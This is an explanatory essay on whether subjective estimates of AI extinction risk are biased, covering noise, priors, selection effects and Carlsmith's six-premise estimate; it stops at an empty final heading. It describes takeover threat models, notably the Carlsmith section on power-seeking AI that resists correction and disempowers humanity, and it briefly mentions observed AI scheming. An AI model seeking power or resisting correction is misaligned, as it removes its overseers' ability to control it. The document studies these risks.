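# Are subjective estimates of AI extinction risk biased toward pessimism or optimism?

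## What it would mean for these estimates to be biased

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for someone's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give such estimates mostly have in mind the two dangers described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): humans could turn very capable AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. For years the figures circulated mainly among specialists. They reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within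 the next decade, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

A figure like Hubinger's is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents. A subjective probability may draw on counts, but it can also rest on argument, analogy or hunch, and two people who know different things can give different numbers without either having reasoned badly. When someone makes many forecasts, others can check their calibration by seeing whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because it can happen at most once.

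### What the numbers refer to

"Doom" may refer to any of three outcomes. Extinction means that everyone, or almost everyone, dies. In an existential catastrophe, humanity permanently loses its prospects, for example by going extinct or by permanently losing control to AI systems while people are still alive. A global catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, and humanity may recover from it. Because extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe, a consistent person's estimate for existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their estimate for extinction, and it may be several times higher.

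Individual estimates range from effectively zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the 99% estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and the near-zero estimate to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Field gives no time horizon for either. Hubinger's "above 10%" is for extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10–20% for extinction within three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. That figure also gives weight to colleagues who worry less. In 2024 his personal figure was more than 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that collects such statements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's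 chief executive, has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither an outcome nor a date.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing. The horizon alone can change the risk a figure implies several-fold. Hubinger's and Hinton's numbers look alike, but if the risk is the same in every decade, Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years is roughly 3.5–7% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure. A steady 10% per decade from now until 2100 would add up to about 54%. Differences in horizon therefore create some of the apparent disagreement between estimates and hide some real disagreement.

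Forecasters also differ in what they assume about precautions. Suppose someone thinks that AI would cause extinction with a probability of 50% if nobody strengthens today's safeguards and 5% if governments and companies do, and gives an 80% chance that they will. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. That person could honestly answer 50%, 14% or 5%, depending on the question. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as expecting a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than people). Because his statement is conditional, a reader could agree with it and still have a low p(doom) if they expect people to wait for better alignment.

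Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids would strike if nobody intervened, and then ask separately whether a space agency could deflect one. The risk from AI cannot be separated from human intervention so cleanly, because people build the hazard and because a company that wants to sell a product has to make it somewhat controllable anyway. A person who states an overall probability can therefore be wrong about the technology or about how people will respond to it. If a high estimate leads governments to take precautions that work, the absence of a catastrophe in the following years does not show that the estimate was exaggerated.

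### What "too high" can mean

Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no frequency to compare an estimate of its probability with. An estimate can be too high or too low only relative to the evidence available when someone made it. A pessimistic error is an estimate of the risk that is higher than that evidence supports, and an optimistic error is one that is lower. Writers on AI also call forecasters "pessimistic" if they expect slow technical progress. That meaning is nearly the opposite, because people who doubt that AI will advance much usually think it is unlikely to cause extinction.

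Survival would not prove a 10% estimate of extinction risk wrong, because that estimate implies a 90% chance of survival. If an observer thinks the risk over some period is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the probability of survival is 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, surviving the period would raise the observer's confidence in the lower estimate from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. If the two estimates were instead 99% and 1%, survival would cut confidence in the higher one from 50% to 1%. Survival can therefore discredit a near-certain prediction of extinction by a given date, but it is only weak evidence against estimates in the middle of the range, where many of the best-known ones lie. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to use it as evidence against the low estimates.

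### Unreliable, slanted or unfit for policy

Critics of p(doom) tend to conflate the claims that the estimates are unreliable, that they lean toward pessimism, and that governments should not act on them. A bathroom scale shows the difference. The scale is noisy if its readings vary by several kilograms from one minute to the next, with no tendency to be too high or too low. It is biased if its readings are, on average, three kilograms too high. It can have either fault without the other. Whether to start a diet based on its readings is a separate question, which depends on the diet's downsides and on what other evidence is available.

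Most of the criticism that followed Hubinger's post concerns reliability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that "10%" sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Hinton, who gives such probabilities himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". These objections don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Some of the figures may hardly be estimates at all. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

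*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) suggests that the bias is toward pessimism. It likens today's forecasters to those of the 1970s who used computer models to predict a collapse from overpopulation, and who gained an "illusory objectivity" from the models. If past predictions of doom were mostly too pessimistic, that would be some evidence that new ones are too, though how much depends on whether the comparison holds.

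Known biases in human judgment could push estimates of AI extinction risk up or down. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, lists several. Estimates could be too high because people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, as killer machines do because of films, and because AI safety researchers may want to believe that they are saving humanity and not just fixing software. They could be too low because people expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid distressing information. titotal also describes a friend who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. He knows nothing about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he answers 5%. That is about 700 times the best scientific figure, which is roughly 1 in 14,000. His answer is clearly too high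 because geologists know that such eruptions are rare. Whether the same modesty inflates estimates of AI risk depends on whether that risk is also tiny, which is disputed.

The spread of opinion also does not look like random scatter around one shared best guess. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own. If that division explains the differing estimates, averaging them would not cancel the errors. One group could be roughly right and the other far off, and the size of the gap between their estimates does not show which.

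### The charge of Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The two Princeton computer scientists start from political legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so a forecaster whose numbers guide policy must be able to convince a sceptic. They see only three ways to do that.

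Insurers ordinarily estimate risk by induction from a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Choosing the class always involves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the choice is harder for some events than for others. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next toss. An estimate of the risk of a car accident might change by a fifth depending on which drivers the insurer counts. For a country leaving the eurozone, analysts must choose between failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency changes. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

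Deduction works from a theory instead. The paper accepts it for only one extinction risk, asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of recorded small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether anyone could control such a system.

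That leaves subjective judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor accept a forecaster's good record as a reason for trust when the question is about elections or wars, but not when it is about AI extinction. For example, if someone with a good record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a tournament in which well-informed participants gave estimates that differed more than a hundredfold.

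Besides calling these estimates unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor see many reasons to suspect that they are inflated, including the kind of people who enter AI research and forecasting, and scoring rules that barely penalize forecasters for overestimating rare events. The direction of the error matters to them because it changes the result of a cost-benefit calculation. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. If the right figure were 0.01%, the same calculation would support a hundredth of the effort.

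Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that there are also reasons why people might underestimate the risk, but they find these "less persuasive" and set them aside. They do so because people use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom. In their view, this makes the burden of evidence "asymmetric", so whoever calls for the restrictions must address the suspicion that the estimates are biased upward. If anyone called for restrictions because the risk is low, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the possibility of downward bias examined just as hard.

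That is a coherent position about who has the burden of proof, but it is not evidence about which way the estimates err. The main text's reasons for thinking the estimates are inflated do bear on direction, but the net bias also depends on the reasons for thinking they are too low. The footnote calls those reasons weaker without listing them.

The burden of proof may also fall on AI developers to justify a low estimate. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and makers in those industries have to show that a product is safe before people use it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He estimates that lowering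 the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because large enough stakes can make almost any small probability look decisive.

### Uncertainty in both directions

The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk, but they also say that restricting AI would probably increase it. They discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times more than they would accept under that label, which implies a threshold near 0.015%. This need not be their own estimate, but if they have no reference class or theory to support a figure of 10%, they have none to support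 0.015% either.

The objection is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the risk is low because the estimates are unreliable. It does not show that the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Not knowing the direction of an error is different from knowing that errors in the two directions balance. The claim that they balance needs evidence, just as the claim that the estimates are inflated does.

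Forecasters who defend such probabilities mostly argue that they are useful. They say that people who refuse to give numbers still call the risk "negligible" or "serious", and that listeners take those words to mean very different things. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers ran confident articles predicting that it would invade and others predicting that it wouldn't. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the crowd's probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion.

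By giving numbers, people can also commit in advance to what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives AI extinction one chance in a million, and gives a 1% chance to some warning sign, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic can raise the extinction estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, without contradicting the earlier estimates, because the probability of extinction given the attack cannot exceed the original probability of extinction divided by the probability of the attack. A worried person who began at 10%, and thought the attack 80% likely, can rise only to 12.5%. Both can then see who better predicted the attack, though their estimates of extinction risk may still both be too high or both be too low.

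## When random error pushes an estimate in one direction

Some critics reason that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are probably too high because nobody can estimate that risk reliably. Random error can have this effect if the true probability is small. A probability cannot fall below zero, so an estimate of a small one has much more room to be too high than too low. The average estimate can then be too high even if no individual judge leans toward pessimism. By contrast, the errors of a noisy bathroom scale average out over many readings because an adult's weight is far from the bottom of the scale.

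### Averages near zero and near certainty

Suppose the evidence supports an extinction risk of 1%. Half the judges in a group estimate 0.1%, ten times too low, and the other half estimate 10%, ten times too high. The errors are the same size as ratios, but the low judges are off by 0.9 percentage points and the high ones by 9. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is therefore 5.05%, about five times the right figure. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 1%.

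Errors that balance in percentage points can also raise the average estimate when some of them would put an answer below 0%. If the right answer is 1%, a judge who would have been three points too low says 0%, because −2% is impossible, and a judge who is three points too high says 4%. Their mean is 2%, twice the right answer.

Near the top of the scale, random error pushes the average estimate down instead. If the evidence supports a 99% risk of extinction, the chance of survival is 1%. Judges who get that chance wrong by a factor of ten in either direction will put extinction at 99.9% or 90%. The mean of those answers is 94.95%, which makes the group look more optimistic than the evidence warrants. In the middle of the scale, the errors cancel out. If the right answer is 50%, judges whose odds are ten times too high or too low will answer about 91% or 9%, and the mean is still 50%.

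The geometric mean corrects the problem only when the probabilities are low. For the answers 99.9% and 90% it is 94.8%, no better than the arithmetic mean. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead treats extinction and survival alike. The odds for those two answers, 999 to 1 and 9 to 1, combine to about 95 to 1, or 99%. The same method gives roughly 1% in the first example.

A simpler remedy is the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If three judges answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. As long as half the errors are upward and half downward, the median doesn't depend on their size or on the choice between percentages, ratios and odds, so it largely avoids this kind of inflation. It gives no protection if most of the judges are wrong in the same direction.

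Sometimes, however, the mean is the right estimate. Suppose someone finds two accounts of AI equally plausible, one putting the risk at 0.1% and the other at 10%. Over 2,000 gambles, 1,000 at each level of risk, about 101 would end badly, so that person's probability should be 5.05%. Reporting the geometric mean of 1% would be too optimistic. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that the usual scoring formulas reward a forecaster with a wide range of estimates for reporting the mean of the range, although the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". But someone deciding how much to spend on precautions should use the mean, because it determines how many deaths to expect.

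So whether a high average exaggerates the risk depends on why the answers differ. If everyone is estimating the same 1% risk with random error, the mean will be too high. But Field's survey found a division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent, which suggests that some of the spread comes from real disagreement. An outsider who can't tell which camp is right should average their figures, weighted by how plausible each camp seems, and the higher figure will dominate the result.

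### Noise in one person's judgment

Random error can also shift a single person's estimate before anyone averages it with others. By the early 1990s, psychologists had two sets of results that seemed contradictory. In experiments where the researchers knew the objective probability, people's estimates stayed too close to the middle, a pattern called conservatism. In experiments where people rated their confidence in their own answers, those who were 99% sure were wrong much more often than 1% of the time. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error in otherwise accurate judgments could produce both patterns, depending on how the researcher sorts the data.

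In a hypothetical example, a judge rates 2,000 hazards, half with a 1% chance of causing a disaster and half with a 10% chance. The judge classifies 80% of each kind correctly and mistakes the other 20% for the other kind. Grouping the hazards by their true risk makes the judge look conservative, because the 1% hazards get an average rating of 2.8% and the 10% hazards get 8.2%. Grouping them by rating makes the same judge look overconfident, because the low ratings are too low and the high ones too high. The 1,000 hazards rated at 1% include 200 that are really 10% hazards, so their average risk is 2.8%, while the average risk of those rated at 10% is 8.2%.

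With AI extinction, people can see the ratings but not the true risk, so they are in the position of someone who sorts by rating. For them, noise is a reason to distrust extreme estimates in both directions. In a paper on combining probability judgments, Ariely and colleagues similarly summarize the experimental literature as showing that individual estimates tend to be too extreme, with clear exceptions. Extreme here means close to 0 or 100%, so the finding counts against an estimate of one in a million as well as one of 99%, and it has little bearing on an estimate of 10%.

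The claim that noise inflates small probabilities relies on the psychologist's other way of sorting, by true risk. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) gives the claim a precise form. In its model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting the remembered episodes that contain it. Each episode has a small chance *d* of being misread, so the person may count an event that wasn't there or miss one that was. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, 10 of which contain the event, and *d* is 5%. On average, the person misses half an event among the 10 and wrongly counts 49.5 among the other 990. The false counts outnumber the misses because far more episodes lack the event than contain it. The total comes to 59, so a true 1% becomes an estimate of 5.9%.

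In general, if *p* is the probability that error-free counting would give, the expected estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d*, which simplifies to (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. With *d* at 5% it gives these values:

| Error-free probability | Expected estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 501 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 32% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |

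Taking a median would not help here, because each person's own estimate already contains the shift and the median person reports about 5.9% too.

Costello and Watts tested the idea by combining answers so that the noise should cancel. They asked people for the probabilities of two events A and B, of both happening, and of at least one happening. Under the rules of probability, the sum of the first two minus the sum of the last two must equal zero. If the model is right, each answer contains the same surplus *d*, so the four surpluses also cancel. The participants' separate answers were biased, but the combination was very close to zero on average. If people had merely relied on rules of thumb, there would have been no particular reason to expect that result.

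Under the model, breaking an event into pieces also raises its estimate. If a person separately estimates the probabilities of *n* mutually exclusive routes to extinction and adds them up, the total exceeds that person's estimate for extinction as a whole by (*n* − 1)*d* on average. With five routes and an error rate *d* of 5%, the average excess is 20 percentage points. Adding up estimates for five routes to survival and leaving extinction as the remainder would inflate the estimate for survival by the same amount.

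It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Nobody has memories of human extinction to count, but Costello and Watts stress that faulty recall is only one possible source of noise. A person who counts imagined futures might misjudge some of them in the same way. A more serious problem is that under the model, no average estimate can be lower than the error rate *d*, so someone who puts the risk at one in a million is evidently doing something else, such as reasoning from a theory or from the frequency of other disasters. The value of *d* is also unknown, and the correction is very sensitive to it. A typical answer of 10% corresponds to an error-free estimate of 5.6% if *d* is 5%, and to zero if *d* is 10%.

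The table modestly supports the critics. Random error pushes estimates upward for any risk below 50%, and many people who worry about AI would agree that the risk is that low. But the push is large relative to the risk only when the risk is tiny. If the evidence supports 30%, noise raises the answer to 32%, which would hardly matter to policy. Noise can explain why people say 5% instead of 0.01% only if 0.01% is the right answer. A critic who uses noise to prove that the estimates are greatly inflated has therefore assumed the low risk that the argument was supposed to establish.

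### If the argument behind the number is wrong

Not every estimate comes from a gut feeling. Some rest on an explicit argument, and then the question is how to allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked on this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

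P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is still just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were 1% instead, the overall risk would be about one in 100,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining the calculation within the same argument would barely change the answer.

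One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument is sound only if its background theory holds, its model fits the case and its calculations are correct. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the argument has only a 73% chance of being sound.

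Random error most affects claims of extreme safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low number, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is bound to be many orders of magnitude higher. The experiment may still have been perfectly safe. A second, independent argument can also reduce the remaining doubt, because both arguments would have to fail.

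Uncertainty about a model can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. In their cases the estimate rises because it starts so close to zero that almost any fallback estimate is higher. The same formula lowers an estimate that starts very high. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of extinction from AI, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 63%.

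Allowing for error moves an estimate toward the fallback, P(X | not A), by an amount that depends on how likely the argument is to fail. The direction of the correction is clear for an estimate of one in a billion even if the fallback is known only roughly, but an estimate of 10% could move either way. If an argument for a 10% risk is as likely to be flawed as sound, a fallback of 1% gives an overall risk of 5.5%, and a fallback of 20% gives 15%. The fallback is hard to choose for AI because refuting one argument for danger does not show that AI is safe. Someone might reject the idea that AI systems will develop drives of their own and still worry that people will use them to build weapons.

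Sceptics also have to allow for the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose someone argues that people can always switch an AI off and arrives at a risk of one in a million. If that argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the sceptic's overall probability should be about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the original estimate. Together with the previous example, this is a good reason to doubt very low or very high estimates that rest on a single argument.

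Narayanan and Kapoor accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that forecasters must account for how error-prone their own assessments are. They add that no model can be used to calculate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice will end up guessing. This objection is fair, and Ord and colleagues themselves say that accurate values for these two quantities can't be obtained, but it concerns the precision of the result, not its direction.

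### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

A forecaster can also treat a rough estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the forecaster had reason to believe beforehand. The noisier the measurement, the more the prior should count. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to people who made rough guesses about how much good a donation would do, acknowledged that the guesses could be wrong in either direction, and then took them at face value.

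Karnofsky illustrates the mistake with two restaurants, one with three reviews that average 5 stars and another with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all beers on the site, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three perfect scores then gets about 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. This adjustment makes sense even if the three reviewers weren't too generous, because a perfect score from so few people is more likely to be partly luck.

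Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for a more general version. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve, the best combined figure is an average of the prior's center and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its typical spread). Suppose the prior is centered on 0 with a spread of 1, and the new estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a spread of 1, the combined figure is 5. If the error has a spread of 10, the combined figure is about 0.1, so the estimate has almost no effect.

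This is the most promising argument that unreliable estimates are too pessimistic. Estimates of AI extinction risk are noisy, so people should adjust them toward their prior, which means a heavy discount if the prior is low but an increase if the prior is higher than the estimate. If a 10% forecast and the prior get equal weight on the odds scale, the combined figure is about 0.3% with a prior of 0.01% and about 18% with a prior of 30%. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates this way, and noted that he would raise a raw figure that was below average.

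The spread of the prior matters as well as its center. Another commenter, David Barry, assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was at the edge of the best 5% of charities. He calculated that a typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of ten thousand. People who accept the same raw estimate can therefore discount it by very different amounts, depending on their priors.

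Ord and Karnofsky also disagreed about the prior's shape. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so improbable that a rough estimate counts for less the more extreme it is. Karnofsky used this to dismiss "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. If the possible error grows as fast as the claim, the adjusted value of paying approaches zero as the claim grows. He complained that *Probing the Improbable* used a cruder method, which just assigns some probability to being completely wrong. Ord replied that the method was consistent with Bayesian probability but used a differently shaped prior, because a bell curve was wrong for such cases.

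The difference is large for AI. Suppose someone's prior gives a 1% chance that advanced AI belongs to a class of technologies that carry a 10% risk of extinction. Even if that person ignores every forecast, the prior alone implies a risk of at least 0.1%. A bell curve centered on a tiny risk can imply far less. Karnofsky wrote that "reference classes are debatable" and that he could not usefully state a prior for charities, even though far more data exist about them.

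### Choosing the worst threat from a long list

Selection could bias estimates toward pessimism even if the errors are random. If someone makes noisy estimates of many threats and picks the one with the highest figure, that figure is probably too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The simplest example in titotal (2026), *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, has two threats, with true risks of 0.25% and 1%. An evaluator estimates the first at 2%, eight times its true value, and the second at 1.1%, which is about right. The smaller threat now looks like the bigger danger.

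titotal then simulates an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. Their true risks follow a power law, under which a threat ten times as dangerous is a hundred times as rare (as a density), starting from a minimum of one in ten million. Each estimate has a random error that typically multiplies or divides the true risk by up to a hundred, with no lean in either direction. In a typical run, the threat at the top of the ranking appears to have a risk of around 1%, while its true risk is around one in a million. The median overestimate is about 60,000-fold. With only ten threats it is still about a thousandfold, and it survives even if the evaluator underestimates every threat by an average factor of a thousand.

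The effect is strongest for threats that people know least about. In another simulation, half of the threats are "speculative", so estimates of them have larger errors, and half are better understood. The top speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although it is really about a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that AI carries about 100 times the existential risk of nuclear war. titotal argues that someone who accepted those estimates, but was much less sure of the one for AI, could still reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk.

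This argument is better than the bare appeal to unreliability because it gives a reason for the error to favor one side. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates inflates the one chosen, even when the noise is symmetric. The amount of inflation depends on how the true risks compare with the errors. With titotal's settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1% is only about one in a thousand. These settings make it nearly certain from the start that neither AI nor anything else on the list is very dangerous, so a high estimate must almost always be an error. A 10% estimate can be 50,000 times too high only if the right figure is one in 500,000.

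On the Effective Altruism Forum, where titotal posted the analysis, a reader named dan.pandori objected that the true risks in the model vary by a factor of about 100 while the errors vary by a factor of about 100 million, and that this choice fully explains the result. titotal reran the model with more varied risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. titotal had already said that the power law was where the argument was most likely to fail. It describes how the sizes of earthquakes or wars vary within one category, and there is no comparable data on how extinction risks vary between categories.

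It is also unclear how far anyone selected AI from a list. titotal grants that the curse would not apply to a single threat chosen at random, but thinks people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier writers ranked it as serious and may have passed on an inflated figure. Another commenter, Jack_S, finds that history implausible because several people independently came to see AI as dangerous, often before anyone had put numbers on a list of threats. Researchers have since observed AI systems scheming and finding ways to attack computers. Evidence that arrives after a threat has reached the top of the list is not subject to the same selection effect, though people may still interpret it in light of the ranking.

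### The premise that would make the difference

Unreliability becomes evidence of pessimism if there are good independent grounds for thinking that the risk is much lower than the forecasts. In the earlier example, suppose the judge still misclassifies 20% of each kind of hazard, but the 1% hazards now outnumber the 10% hazards by 99 to 1. Of 10,000 hazards, the judge rates 2,060 at 10%, but only 80 of these actually carry a 10% risk. The average risk of the 2,060 is about 1.3%. If most of the hazards were 10% hazards instead, a judge with the same error rate would mislead us with the low ratings.

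People disagree about the mix of hazards for AI. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* rejects the common intuition that a precedent for smaller disasters implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. On that view, a person can reasonably start with a far smaller number and demand strong evidence before raising it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* criticizes the opposite habit among machine learning researchers, many of whom seem to assume that things will go well until there is overwhelming evidence that they won't. If that assumption is only a habit, discounting forecasts toward it would make them too optimistic.

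Jim Buhler, another commenter on titotal's post, asked where a suitable prior could come from. Health charities have a track record, so a new one that looks extremely effective is probably closer to the average than it seems. It's much less clear whether a threat from a new technology should resemble the average of some larger set of threats, or which threats belong in that set. Another commenter, Daniel_Friedrich, couldn't tell which way a modest prior should move an estimate of AI risk. It might mean giving more weight to the possibility that human-level AI is too hard to build, but Friedrich noted that this is itself a confident prediction that AI will depart from its recent course.

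## Estimates built by multiplying steps

It is hard to choose a prior for a technology that resembles nothing before it, so some forecasters split the path to catastrophe into steps. They judge how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply the answers. The multiplication itself is exact. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

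These estimates can be biased only by the choice of steps and the probabilities people give them. Critics disagree about whether the results tend to be too low or too high.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, a system with a badly chosen goal could have a reason to take control from humans and resist correction. Carlsmith divides this worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming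 the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
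| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The estimate covers existential catastrophe by one route and by one date, so it excludes people using AI as a weapon, and it includes catastrophes in which nobody dies. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to the premises would be enough to produce this rise, since raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, doubles the product.

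Errors in the individual probabilities also compound. If the 'right' probabilities are each ten points higher than those in the table (with the last capped at 100%), the product is about 12.7%. If they are each ten points lower, it is about 1.6%. These results differ eightfold, yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third deserves 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

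This makes the estimate unreliable, but it doesn't by itself push the estimate up or down. If the errors on different steps are independent and average zero in percentage points, the products will be right on average. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who is too gloomy about one step is probably too gloomy about the others. If half the judges in a group are ten points too high on every step and half are ten points too low, the average product is about 7%, somewhat above the correct 5.1%. A larger bias would require some reason for the judges as a group to err in the same direction on most steps.

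### The multiple-stage fallacy

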